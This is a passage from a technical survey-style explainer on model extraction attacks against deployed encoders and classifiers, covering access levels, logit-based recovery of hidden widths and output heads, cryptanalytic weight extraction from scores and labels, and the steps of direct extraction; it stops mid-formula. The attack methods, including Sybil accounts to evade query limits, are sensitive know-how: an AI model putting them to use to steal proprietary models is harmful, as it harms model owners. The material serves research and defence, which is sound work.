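# Attacker access to a deployed encoder and what each level allows in model extraction

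## Encoders, heads and the levels of access

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector. The list often contains 1,000 to 3,000 numbers, and inputs with similar content produce vectors that are close together. One encoder can serve many tasks. A shop, for example, can use the same vectors to search its catalogue and sort its customer reviews. Good encoders are expensive to train. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of more than a million dollars for a large version of BERT, a text encoder. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere therefore keep their encoders on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send in a text and get back a vector.

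A customer can save the vectors an encoder returns and train another network to produce the same ones. This is model extraction, or model stealing, which means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists it among the main threats to models that companies offer as a service. The deployed model is called the victim, and a copy of a victim encoder is called a stolen encoder. How far an attacker gets depends partly on what the service returns, which can be anything from a single word to the model's internal vectors. The owner can try to detect the attack while queries arrive, or can later run an ownership test, a statistical test of whether a suspect model is a copy of the victim.

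### One photograph through SimCLR

Many encoders use self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data itself rather than from human labels. A standard example for images is SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020).

From a photograph of a dog, the training program makes two altered versions, called views, by applying random changes called augmentations. One view might be a close crop of the head with shifted colours, and the other a crop of the whole animal in grey. The encoder *f*, typically a 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, maps each view *x* to a representation *y* = *f*(*x*) of 2,048 numbers. (Chen and colleagues write *h* for this vector.) A much smaller network, the projection head *g*, maps *y* to a projected output *z* = *g*(*y*) of 128 numbers. In SimCLR, the head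 has two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training compares the projected outputs and never the representations themselves. The program processes a large batch of photographs at once, so each view has one partner, the other view of the same photograph, and many strangers. For a view *i* with partner *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

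Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar views from dissimilar ones, and the sum runs over every other view in the batch. This loss is a version of InfoNCE that Chen and colleagues call NT-Xent. It is contrastive, which means it falls when views of the same input move closer together and views of different inputs move apart.

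A batch of two photographs, for example, has four views, two of each photograph. With τ = 0.5, if a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the two views of the other photograph, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is log 3, about 1.10. Training averages this loss over all pairs, in both directions, and adjusts the weights of *f* and *g* together to reduce it.

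### Why engineers discard the head, and what a customer does with the rest

Once training ends, engineers normally throw *g* away and keep *f*, because classifiers work better on *y* than on *z*. Chen and colleagues found a difference of more than 10%, and also found that *z* had lost information that *y* still held, such as how far an image had been turned. The training loss falls when the two views of the dog produce the same *z*, so training removes from *z* whatever the augmentations change. That includes colour, which someone sorting photographs of flowers may need.

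In *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at what the head drops. They used the simplest possible head, a single matrix *A* with *z* = *Ay*, and split each representation into a part that *A* uses and a part that *A* sends to zero, which therefore cannot influence the loss. Yet a classifier given only the second part beat one given *z* on every dataset tested except ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

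Encoders trained without a head perform worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Gupta and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for an encoder trained with no head and 68% for ordinary SimCLR. They hypothesize that the head selects some directions of *y* for the loss to act on, which leaves the others free to hold information that the loss would otherwise remove.

What remains after training is *f*, and *y* is what the customer buys. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, describes two current text encoders that return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, and works through a typical use. The customer takes 1,000 food reviews with star ratings, buys a vector for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the stars from the vector. The encoder stays on OpenAI's side throughout, so every new review costs another query. (The guide gives no account of the network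 behind the vectors, and OpenAI scales them to length 1 before returning them. To call such a vector *y* is to say that it is the one sold for general use, and no more than that.)

Researchers have made this everyday use into a test of encoders called linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on top of it using a labelled dataset, and report the accuracy on held-out images. Dziedzic and colleagues use this test to evaluate both victim and stolen encoders.

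### What the attacker is after

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted extraction attacks by two goals. Write *m*(*x*) for the class that the victim picks for input *x*, *m̂*(*x*) for the copy's pick, and *c* for the correct class. Then, for inputs drawn from some distribution *D*,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,c)\sim D}[\hat{m}(x) = c], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat{m}(x) = m(x)]$$

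Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the victim classifies huskies as wolves, a copy with perfect fidelity does too, while a copy built for accuracy should not. A thief who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone planning a further attack, such as searching the copy for adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors) in the hope that they also fool the victim. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where copy and victim agree on every possible input. An attacker who sees only outputs cannot get any closer to the victim than this, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the network's outputs.

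An encoder has no classes, so accuracy and fidelity need new definitions. Accuracy becomes the stolen encoder's score under linear evaluation, usually on several tasks. Fidelity becomes the closeness between the copy's vectors and the victim's. A copy can have high accuracy and low fidelity. If it produces the victim's vectors all rotated by the same angle about the origin, a linear classifier works equally well on them, since its weights can be rotated to match, but the two encoders' vectors may look unrelated when compared number by number. A high score under linear evaluation is therefore stronger evidence that the copy is useful than that it resembles the victim.

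The simplest attack on an encoder is direct extraction. The attacker sends inputs to the victim encoder, stores the representations it returns, and trains a copy to reproduce them, without using a head. The loss can be the mean squared error between the copy's and the victim's representations, or InfoNCE with the victim's representation as the positive example.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, defines a query as one input sent and one output received, and the query budget as the number of queries an attack requires. The budget matters because services charge per use and often limit it. At the prices in OpenAI's guide, a million page-length texts cost about $16 with the smaller encoder and about $104 with the larger, so the fee alone may not deter an attacker. An attacker can try to get round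 limits per customer with Sybil accounts, which are several accounts controlled by one person.

### The levels of access

The usual list of access levels for classifiers comes from Jagielski and colleagues. The attacker sees only the winning label, the label with its score, the top *k* scores, all scores, or all logits. Logits are the raw numbers from the output head, the last layer of a classifier or language model, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Dziedzic and colleagues considered access to encoders, where the attacker may see *y*, *z* or the head *g*.

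Not every level of access exists as a product. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks, gives everyday examples of the two extremes, in which the attacker gets only a label or the full set of weights. The clearest commercial example of access to the top few scores is in *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no production model that returned complete logits, and used that setting as a first step in developing attacks on real services.

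| Access level | What the attacker obtains | Product or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Label access | The winning class or token | Some email spam filters and auto-completion systems (Salem and colleagues) |
| Score access, top *k* | The *k* highest probabilities and the classes or tokens they belong to | OpenAI's chat API: log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, though support varies by model |
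| Score access, all classes | A probability for every class | Laboratory: a classifier with 1,000 classes that Jagielski and colleagues attacked |
| Score access, logits | A raw score for every class or token | Laboratory: the starting point of Carlini and colleagues |
| Output-only access | The representation *y* | Embedding APIs from OpenAI and Cohere |
| Projected-output access | The projected output *z*, with or without *y* | Laboratory: a case that Dziedzic and colleagues assess |
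| Head access | *g*(*v*) for any vector *v* the attacker chooses, or the weights of *g* | Hypothetical: an owner who exposes the head, which Dziedzic and colleagues raise as a possibility |
| Full weights | Every parameter of the model | A model that runs on customers' own devices (Salem and colleagues) |

The separate level for a label with its score is the top-*k* row with *k* equal to 1. Within the classifier rows, each level gives all the information in the levels above it, since anyone who holds all the logits can compute the probabilities, the top few classes and the top label. The encoder rows do not continue that sequence, because a representation has no classes and an attacker who holds *y* cannot compute a victim's labels without the output head. The row for full weights only marks the end of the scale, since an attacker who has them has nothing left to extract.

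The table also leaves out what the attacker may send. OpenAI's chat reference describes a logit bias setting that lets a user add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks one. An attacker can therefore learn more from one service than from another that returns the same scores.

### Three meanings of "access to the head"

"Access to the head" covers situations that give an attacker quite different powers. Dziedzic and colleagues mention together a victim that releases the projected outputs *z* and an attacker who can access the head *g*. Their "Access Head" attack trains the copy on the vectors *z*, so its results apply to projected outputs and don't show what an attacker could do with the head itself.

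Suppose the service returns only *z*. The attacker sends an image *x* and receives *g*(*f*(*x*)), but doesn't see the encoder's output *y*. The natural approach is to train a new encoder and head together to reproduce *z*, then discard the new head. The new encoder's representations may be useful, but nothing in this procedure forces them to match the victim's *y*.

If the service returns *y* and also runs *g* on request, the attacker can submit any vector to *g*, including ones that the victim's encoder would not produce from any image, such as the output of a half-trained copy. The attacker can then compare the copy and the victim after the same head. However, the service returns only the output *g*(*v*), and training by gradient descent also requires information about how *g*(*v*) changes when *v* changes slightly. The attacker has to estimate this from further queries or fit an imitation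 of *g* first. All of these queries count against the query budget and pass through the owner's servers, where the owner can record them.

An attacker who has *y* and the weights of *g* escapes both constraints. They can run the head on their own machine as often as needed, without the owner seeing, and can compute exact gradients and find which directions of *y* the head ignores. Having the weights may add little to query access in practice, since *g* is small and Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer ReLU networks from outputs alone. But their method assumes 64-bit outputs and a hidden layer narrower than the input, and a projection head does not necessarily meet either condition.

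### Output heads and projection heads

A language model also ends in a head, but intuitions about one kind of head do not always hold for the other. The body of the model turns the text so far into a hidden vector of *h* numbers. The output head multiplies that vector by a matrix *W* with one row per token, which gives one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues point out that *l* is much larger than *h*. In the LLaMA models, *h* lies between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* is 32,000; GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000. The logits therefore form a longer list than the hidden vector, but they normally hold the same information.

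A projection head usually compresses its input. SimCLR's reduces 2,048 numbers to 128, so many different representations map to the same *z* and can't be distinguished using *z* alone. Gupta and colleagues note that in practice the output of a projection head is no wider than its input. They also found that the projected outputs had lower rank than the representations, meaning they vary along fewer independent directions.

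The output head of an image classifier, like the projection head, tends to reduce the number of dimensions. In a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000. The terminology is confusing because Carlini and colleagues call *W* the "embedding projection layer", although it increases the number of dimensions and stays in the model permanently.

### Access is separate from knowledge

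Jagielski and colleagues distinguish model access, which concerns what the service returns, from what the attacker already knows. They divide that knowledge into domain knowledge, which concerns the task, and deployment knowledge, which concerns the victim's architecture, training procedure and training data. The more common terms black-box, grey-box and white-box combine access and knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues call access black-box if outputs are the only information available, white-box if the architecture and parameters are known, and grey-box anywhere in between. These terms do not match the order of the rows in the table, because an attacker who sees only labels but knows the architecture is grey-box, while one who receives every representation in full but knows nothing else is black-box.

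Dziedzic and colleagues list what an attacker might know about an encoder, including its architecture, augmentations, loss function and training data, and allow for attackers with and without knowledge of each. Some attacks depend on this knowledge. For example, an attacker who receives only *y* can try to train a substitute for the missing head, but needs to know which augmentations and loss the victim used to do it well.

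The data available for queries also matters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* separates attackers who hold the victim's training data, or a stand-in for it, from those who must synthesise queries and refine them using the victim's outputs. In one of their main experiments, Dziedzic and colleagues trained the victim on the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and drew the attacker's queries from its test images. The basic attack also starts from a copy with an architecture similar to the victim's. That attacker has output-only access but knows much more than one who buys vectors from a company that publishes neither its architecture nor its data.

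## What each kind of output can reveal in theory

### Counting bits

The simplest limit on what an attacker can learn comes from counting the possible answers. If a service has *M* possible answers to a query, one answer carries at most log₂ *M* bits. A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A representation of 512 numbers in float32, a format that uses 32 bits per number, carries at most 512 × 32 = 16,384 bits. A projected output of 128 such numbers carries at most 4,096 bits.

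Suppose an attacker sends 9,000 queries to a network with 21 million parameters, roughly the size of a 34-layer ResNet. In float32, the network's weights take up 672 million bits.

| Output | Most bits per query | Most bits from 9,000 queries | Share of 672 million | Queries needed to reach 672 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class label | 3.3 | 29,897 | 0.004% | 202 million |
| Projected output, 128 numbers | 4,096 | 36.9 million | 5.5% | 164,063 |
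| Representation, 512 numbers | 16,384 | 147.5 million | 21.9% | 41,016 |

Choosing queries cleverly does not get around the limit. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, a study of systems that judge where an image came from, gives a proof that applies here. If each query has *M* possible answers, *q* queries can produce at most *M*^*q* different sequences of answers, and so at most *M*^*q* different copies. If each copy succeeds against at most a fraction ρ of equally likely victims, the attacker's chance of success is at most ρ*M*^*q*. For example, if a victim's weights contain a random string of 30,000 bits that the copy must reproduce, an attacker with 9,000 labels, each from ten classes, succeeds with probability below 2^−102.

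Capacity is only an upper limit on how much an output can reveal about the model. A service that returned the customer's 32-by-32 colour image would send 24,576 bits per query and reveal nothing about any model. Real outputs also repeat some of what the attacker could already guess. If a half-trained copy predicts the victim's label 90% of the time, and the remaining cases spread evenly over the other nine classes, the next label carries about 0.79 bits on average, compared with 3.3 if all ten classes were equally likely. The numbers in a representation tend to vary together, and the last digits of each may be little more than rounding error.

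The 672 million figure also overstates what an attacker needs. Many sets of weights compute the same function, a copy can be accurate without matching that function exactly, and the attacker has their own data and knowledge. So the table doesn't show that 9,000 labels are too few for a useful copy, or that 41,016 representations are enough for an exact one.

In the worst case, even detailed outputs help an attacker little. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks with 3*k* neurons per layer that return zero on all but a fraction *p*^−*k* of inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. An attacker who sees every logit still needs on the order of *p*^*k* queries to find the exceptions. With 8-bit pixels and *k* = 10, a width of 30 forces about 2^80 queries. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but any claim that an attack is efficient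 must rest on an assumption that rules them out.

### Output heads: the hidden width and the matrix

Linear output heads have a structure that gives much more away. As before, *W* is the matrix that turns a hidden vector of *h* numbers into *l* logits. Suppose the attacker sends *n* prompts and writes the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors for the same prompts, then

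$$\underset{l\times n}{Q} = \underset{l\times h}{W}\;\underset{h\times n}{H}$$

Carlini and colleagues used this equation to show that the rank of *Q*, the number of linearly independent columns, equals the hidden width *h* whenever *W* and *H* both have rank *h*. Every column of *Q* is a linear combination of the *h* columns of *W*, so the rank of *Q* is at most *h*. Because *W* has rank *h*, there is a matrix *L* with *LW* = *I*, so *LQ* = *H*. Multiplying by a matrix never raises the rank, so the rank of *Q* is at least that of *H*, which is *h*. The attacker knows neither *W* nor *H*, but can compute the rank of *Q* from the answers alone.

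Take a model with hidden width 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and three prompts:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=WH=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sees only *Q*. Its third column is the second minus the first, so *Q* has rank 2. From this the attacker learns that each of the model's hidden vectors has two numbers, although each answer has four.

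On a real computer, rounding errors give *Q* full rank almost always, so the attacker instead computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each independent direction, and looks for the largest ratio between one value and the next. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on open models, the method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden width of 768. At the model's default precision, its hidden vectors vary along only 757 directions, and the other 11 appear, very faintly, only in 64-bit arithmetic. The method therefore counts the directions a model uses, which may be fewer than its hidden width.

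It also needs more logits than hidden numbers. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 2,048 hidden numbers gives a *Q* of rank at most 1,000, so the attacker learns only that the hidden width is at least 1,000.

The same matrix yields the head itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The singular value decomposition writes *Q* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where the *h* columns of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by *V* gives

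$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

where *G* = *HV* is an invertible *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker can compute the left-hand side and so obtains *WG*. In the small example no decomposition is necessary, since the first two columns of *Q* will do:

$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This copy preserves some properties of *W*. In both matrices, the row for token 3 is the sum of the rows for tokens 1 and 2, and the row for token 4 is twice the first row minus the second. Lengths and angles can change. For example, the rows for tokens 1 and 2 are at right angles in *W* but at 45 degrees in the copy.

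More queries cannot remove *G*, because for any invertible matrix *S*, a head *WS*⁻¹ applied to hidden vectors *Sv* gives the same logits as *W* applied to *v*. If the network before the head ends in a fully connected linear layer, that layer can absorb *S*, and the two models then give the same logits for every prompt. Most language models put a normalisation layer before the head, which narrows the possibilities. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker could in principle recover *W* up to an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), which leaves about *h*²/2 unknown numbers instead of *h*². Their efficient algorithm still leaves all *h*² unknown, which is about 17 million numbers for a head of 131 million weights when *h* = 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

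### What softmax removes

Probabilities contain slightly less than logits. If someone adds the same number *c* to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, because the factor *e*^*c* cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this formula, *z* stands for a logit, not a projected output. The first prompt in the example has logits 1, 2, 3 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032. Adding 100 to each logit gives 101, 102, 103 and 100, and the probabilities stay exactly the same.

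Probabilities preserve the differences between logits, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, called the log-odds, equals the difference between their logits. An attacker with all the probabilities can pick a reference token, set its logit to 0 and compute the rest relative to it. Taking token 1 as the reference turns the columns of *Q* into (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, −3, −1, 3). The third is still the second minus the first, so the rank is still 2. In unlucky cases, where some hidden vector would raise all the logits equally, the rank drops by one. The attacker can use the matrix of relative logits to recover each row of *W* minus the reference row, again up to *G*. Full probabilities are nearly as good as logits for this purpose.

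### A private head on a public encoder

The unknown matrix *G* disappears if the attacker can compute the hidden vectors *H*. This happens when a company trains its own classifier on top of a public encoder and sells access to the classifier. The attacker can run the same encoder, so only *W* is secret.

In the running example, suppose the attacker knows that the first two prompts have hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The probabilities give log-odds of −1 and 2 for token 4 against token 1. If (*a*, *b*) is the difference between the two tokens' rows in *W*, then

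$$a+2b=-1,\qquad 3a+b=2$$

and the only solution is *a* = 1, *b* = −1. That is exactly the row for token 4 minus the row for token 1.

Yao states the general rule that if a public encoder produces *p* numbers and the service returns the full vector of probabilities, *p* queries recover the whole softmax head, provided their feature vectors are linearly independent. The number of classes doesn't matter, because each answer gives one equation for every class. Recovering a classifier on an encoder that produces 2,048 numbers takes 2,048 queries, or 2,049 if the classifier adds a constant to each logit. Carlini and colleagues credit Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues with a similar 2021 method for language models with a public encoder and a private last layer.

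Rounding the scores makes the recovered weights less exact. If each log-odds value is off by at most η, Yao's bound on the error in a recovered weight vector is ‖Φ⁻¹‖√*p* η, where Φ is the matrix of feature vectors and ‖Φ⁻¹‖ is large when some of them are nearly dependent. With *p* = 2,048, η = 0.0001 and ‖Φ⁻¹‖ = 100, the bound is about 0.45, which could be as large as the weights. An attacker can therefore reduce the error by using varied inputs, or more than *p* of them. Very small probabilities also increase the error, because rounding that barely changes the logarithm of 0.5 can greatly change the logarithm of a tiny probability.

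This attack recovers a head from a known encoder. Stealing an encoder is the reverse problem, and it can't be solved with linear equations because the unknown part is a deep nonlinear network.

### Projection heads: *z* adds nothing to *y*

An attacker who already has the representation *y* for an input learns nothing more about the encoder *f* from the projected output *z* for the same input. The service computes *z* = *g*(*y*), so the input affects *z* only through *y*. Any two encoders that map the input to the observed *y* will produce the same *z* with the same head *g*, so the attacker can't use *z* to tell them apart. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that processing a value cannot add information about where the value came from.

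An attacker who does not know the head can still learn about *g* from *z*, because each pair of *y* and *z* is an example of what the head does. That could help indirectly, since the owner trained *f* and *g* together and the head may reveal something about the loss or the augmentations. The argument also assumes that the attacker receives *y* exactly. If a service rounds *y* or scales it to length 1, but computes *z* from the original vector, *z* may contain some of what the rounding or scaling removed. Even when *z* contains no new information, a copy might learn faster with it as an extra target, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

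If the service returns only *z*, the attacker can't see whatever the head discards. For example, a head that adds two numbers maps both (1, 2) and (3, 0) to 3. An attacker who knows that the head adds its inputs can work out that *y* lies on the line *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 3, but not where. A linear head from 512 numbers to 128 leaves at least 384 independent directions in which *y* can change without changing *z*, and one from SimCLR's 2,048 numbers to 128 leaves at least 1,920. A ReLU inside the head doesn't lower these minimums, because the head is still linear within small regions.

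It may seem that many queries could make up for this, but they can't. Let the head be a matrix *A*, and let *N* be a matrix whose columns span the directions that *A* sends to zero, so that *AN* = 0. For any function *u* of the input, define a second encoder

$$f'(x)=f(x)+N\,u(x),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad A f'(x)=A f(x)\ \text{ for every } x$$

The two encoders produce the same *z* on every input, so an attacker who sees only *z* cannot tell them apart, even with the weights of *A* and unlimited queries. One choice of *u* cancels the part of *f*(*x*) that the head ignores. If *f*(*x*) encodes a flower's colour only in that part, a copy can reproduce every *z* without containing any information about colour.

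This matters little if the victim's representations hardly vary along the ignored directions. The classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained on the ignored part of *y* suggest that those directions often do carry information. Still, a copy trained on *z* doesn't have to be the worst encoder consistent with the victim's answers. It is a network trained on natural images and may learn colour anyway, though from the attacker's data and training rather than from the victim.

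### Exact extraction from scores

Cryptographers have found ways to recover every weight of some ReLU networks from their outputs, up to changes that leave the function the same. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into cells, and within each cell every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The slope changes only at the border of a cell, where some neuron switches on or off.

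A network with one input and one neuron shows the idea. Let the output be 3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) + 1. An attacker who increases *x* step by step sees a constant output of 1 until *x* = 2, and a slope of 6 from there on. The position of the kink shows that the neuron switches at 2, and the change in slope gives the product of the two weights. (The attacker cannot separate 2 × 3 from 1 × 6, but both give the same function.)

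With more neurons, it becomes hard to tell on which side of the kink a neuron is active. If the slope rises from 1 to 7, either a neuron has switched on and added 6, or a neuron that was contributing −6 has switched off. Researchers call the weights without this information the neuron's signature, and the missing information its sign. Once they have the signatures and signs for one layer, they can calculate the inputs to the next layer and repeat the process there.

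In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered signatures with a polynomial number of queries, which grows like a fixed power of the network's size. But they had to guess the signs, and the number of guesses doubles with every neuron. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the guessing and tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, pointed out that this test assumed the signatures were already known, and that the existing method for finding them did not work in deep layers. Their own attack uses only queries from start to finish. According to Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, it raised the practical depth of extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

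All this requires precise scores, because the attacker measures slopes by comparing outputs at nearly identical inputs. The earlier attacks assumed logits with 64-bit precision.

### Exact extraction from labels

An attacker who sees only labels but can choose inputs freely can precisely locate points on the decision boundary, where the answer changes from "dog" to "car". Starting with one input of each kind, they can query the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. Thirty queries locate the boundary to about a billionth of the original distance, even though each label carries only a few bits. Labels don't show slopes, however, and they usually stay the same when the input crosses from one cell to another.

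Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels. It took exponential time, and the networks they attacked had at most four hidden neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then found a method that needs only polynomial time, under assumptions about the network. It relies on the fact that the decision boundary is flat inside each cell and normally bends where it enters another. The attack goes as follows:

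1. Find a point on the decision boundary by repeated halving.
2. Move along the boundary until it bends, and measure its direction on both sides of the bend.
3. Collect many bends and group those that come from the same neuron. For a first-layer neuron they all lie on one flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface is the neuron's signature.
4. Find the sign of each neuron.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, and repeat.

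Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons, but their test did not rely on labels alone. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept that used the victim's internal state, for example to calculate directions that a real attacker would have to measure. The test also left out the time needed to group the bends. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the original procedure would take 847 hours to group 2,000 bends, and presents another that takes about a minute.

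The claim of polynomial time also has an exception. The attack can recover a neuron only if it finds places where the neuron switches, and some neurons are active for nearly all inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothes and found that the most extreme neurons switched exponentially less often as depth increased. Missing a neuron that is always on puts errors into every later layer, although missing one that never switches on does no harm. They infer the always-on neurons from bends that belong to the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as those neurons stay on, which they almost always do.

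The other obstacle was recovering the neurons' signs. The method of Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues moves away from a bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next switch in a later layer. It assumes that this distance is usually shorter on the active side. In deep layers this is little better than guessing, and Tang and colleagues measured 52% to 57% accuracy per bend on a CIFAR-10 network. In September 2026, Tang's and Ito's teams published similar alternatives that need only the directions already measured. A neuron affects the direction of the decision boundary only on its active side, so a statistical comparison of the directions on both sides with the neuron's signature shows which side is active. With 50 bends per neuron, Ito and colleagues found 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier, against 337 for the older method. Tang and colleagues combined their comparison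 with a system of equations and recovered all 512 signs in a network with eight hidden layers, assuming that the attacker already had the signatures and all earlier layers.

Ito and colleagues also assembled the full attack, the first to extract trained deep networks of this kind from labels alone. The victim networks were small, with 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies gave the same label as the victim on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures don't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes. Checking agreement on all inputs is impractical in general, since Jagielski and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with both sets of weights.

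The attack used about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. The smaller network has 13,546 parameters, or about 433,000 bits in float32. Five billion ten-class labels could carry about 17 billion bits, roughly 40,000 times the number needed to specify those parameters.

Extraction has also begun to work on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, using about 2 billion labels and less than 13 hours of computing.

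Even an attacker who reproduces the victim's label for every input cannot learn from labels alone how confident the victim is. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function of the input to each, changes no label. For example, logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0 give class 3 with a probability of 64%. Doubling them still gives class 3, but with a probability of 86%.

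### How far exact extraction reaches towards encoders

The label attacks by Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the target is a fully connected ReLU network running at high precision. Researchers are working to remove the first assumption, for example in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026). The input assumption is a serious obstacle to attacking image services, because the attacks depend on very small changes to the input and an ordinary image file holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255.

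An encoder that returns *y* is closer to a model that returns scores than to one that returns labels. An attacker can treat each number in *y* as a logit, and where the slope of one changes, the slopes of many others usually change too. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) examines this use of vector-valued outputs to find signatures. The attacks on logits would be a real threat to a small, fully connected ReLU encoder if a company sold access to its full-precision outputs.

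Carlini and colleagues list the reasons exact extraction fails on production language models, and most of them apply to commercial text encoders too. The input is a sequence of tokens, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount. The networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, contain attention and normalisation layers, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network these attacks have recovered. The outputs have limited precision. If a service scales its vectors to length 1, extraction is harder still because the output is no longer linear even within a cell.

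Attackers of real encoders therefore train a copy instead of solving for the weights, and much less theory applies to that approach. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that a broad family of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with a network's depth to imitate deep networks with random weights. Trained encoders do not have random weights, and the proof gives no estimate of how many queries it takes to copy one.

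## Experiments comparing labels and scores with representations

Researchers have measured how well such copying works, mostly in 2022 and 2023 and mostly on small image encoders. Two groups compared representations with labels directly, and both found that an attacker does better with representations. Their experiments also show that the loss and the choice of query images can matter more than the kind of output, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

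### Direct extraction step by step

In the version that Dziedzic and colleagues published, the attacker sets up a new network *f̂* with an architecture similar to the victim's and then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a batch of images from the attacker's own collection.
2. Make two views of each image. (An augmentation may also leave the image as it is.)
3. Send one view to the victim and store the representation *y* that comes back.
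4. Run the copy on the other view to get its representation *ŷ*.
5. Compute a loss that measures how badly *ŷ* matches *y*.
6. Change the copy's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The victim's output is a fixed target, so the attacker needs no gradients from the victim, and only step 3 involves the owner's servers. Dziedzic and colleagues used no augmentations with most losses. Both views are then the image itself, so the attacker can send each image once, save the output and train on it repeatedly.

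The simplest loss is the mean squared error (MSE). For representations of *n* numbers it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_j - y_j)^2$$

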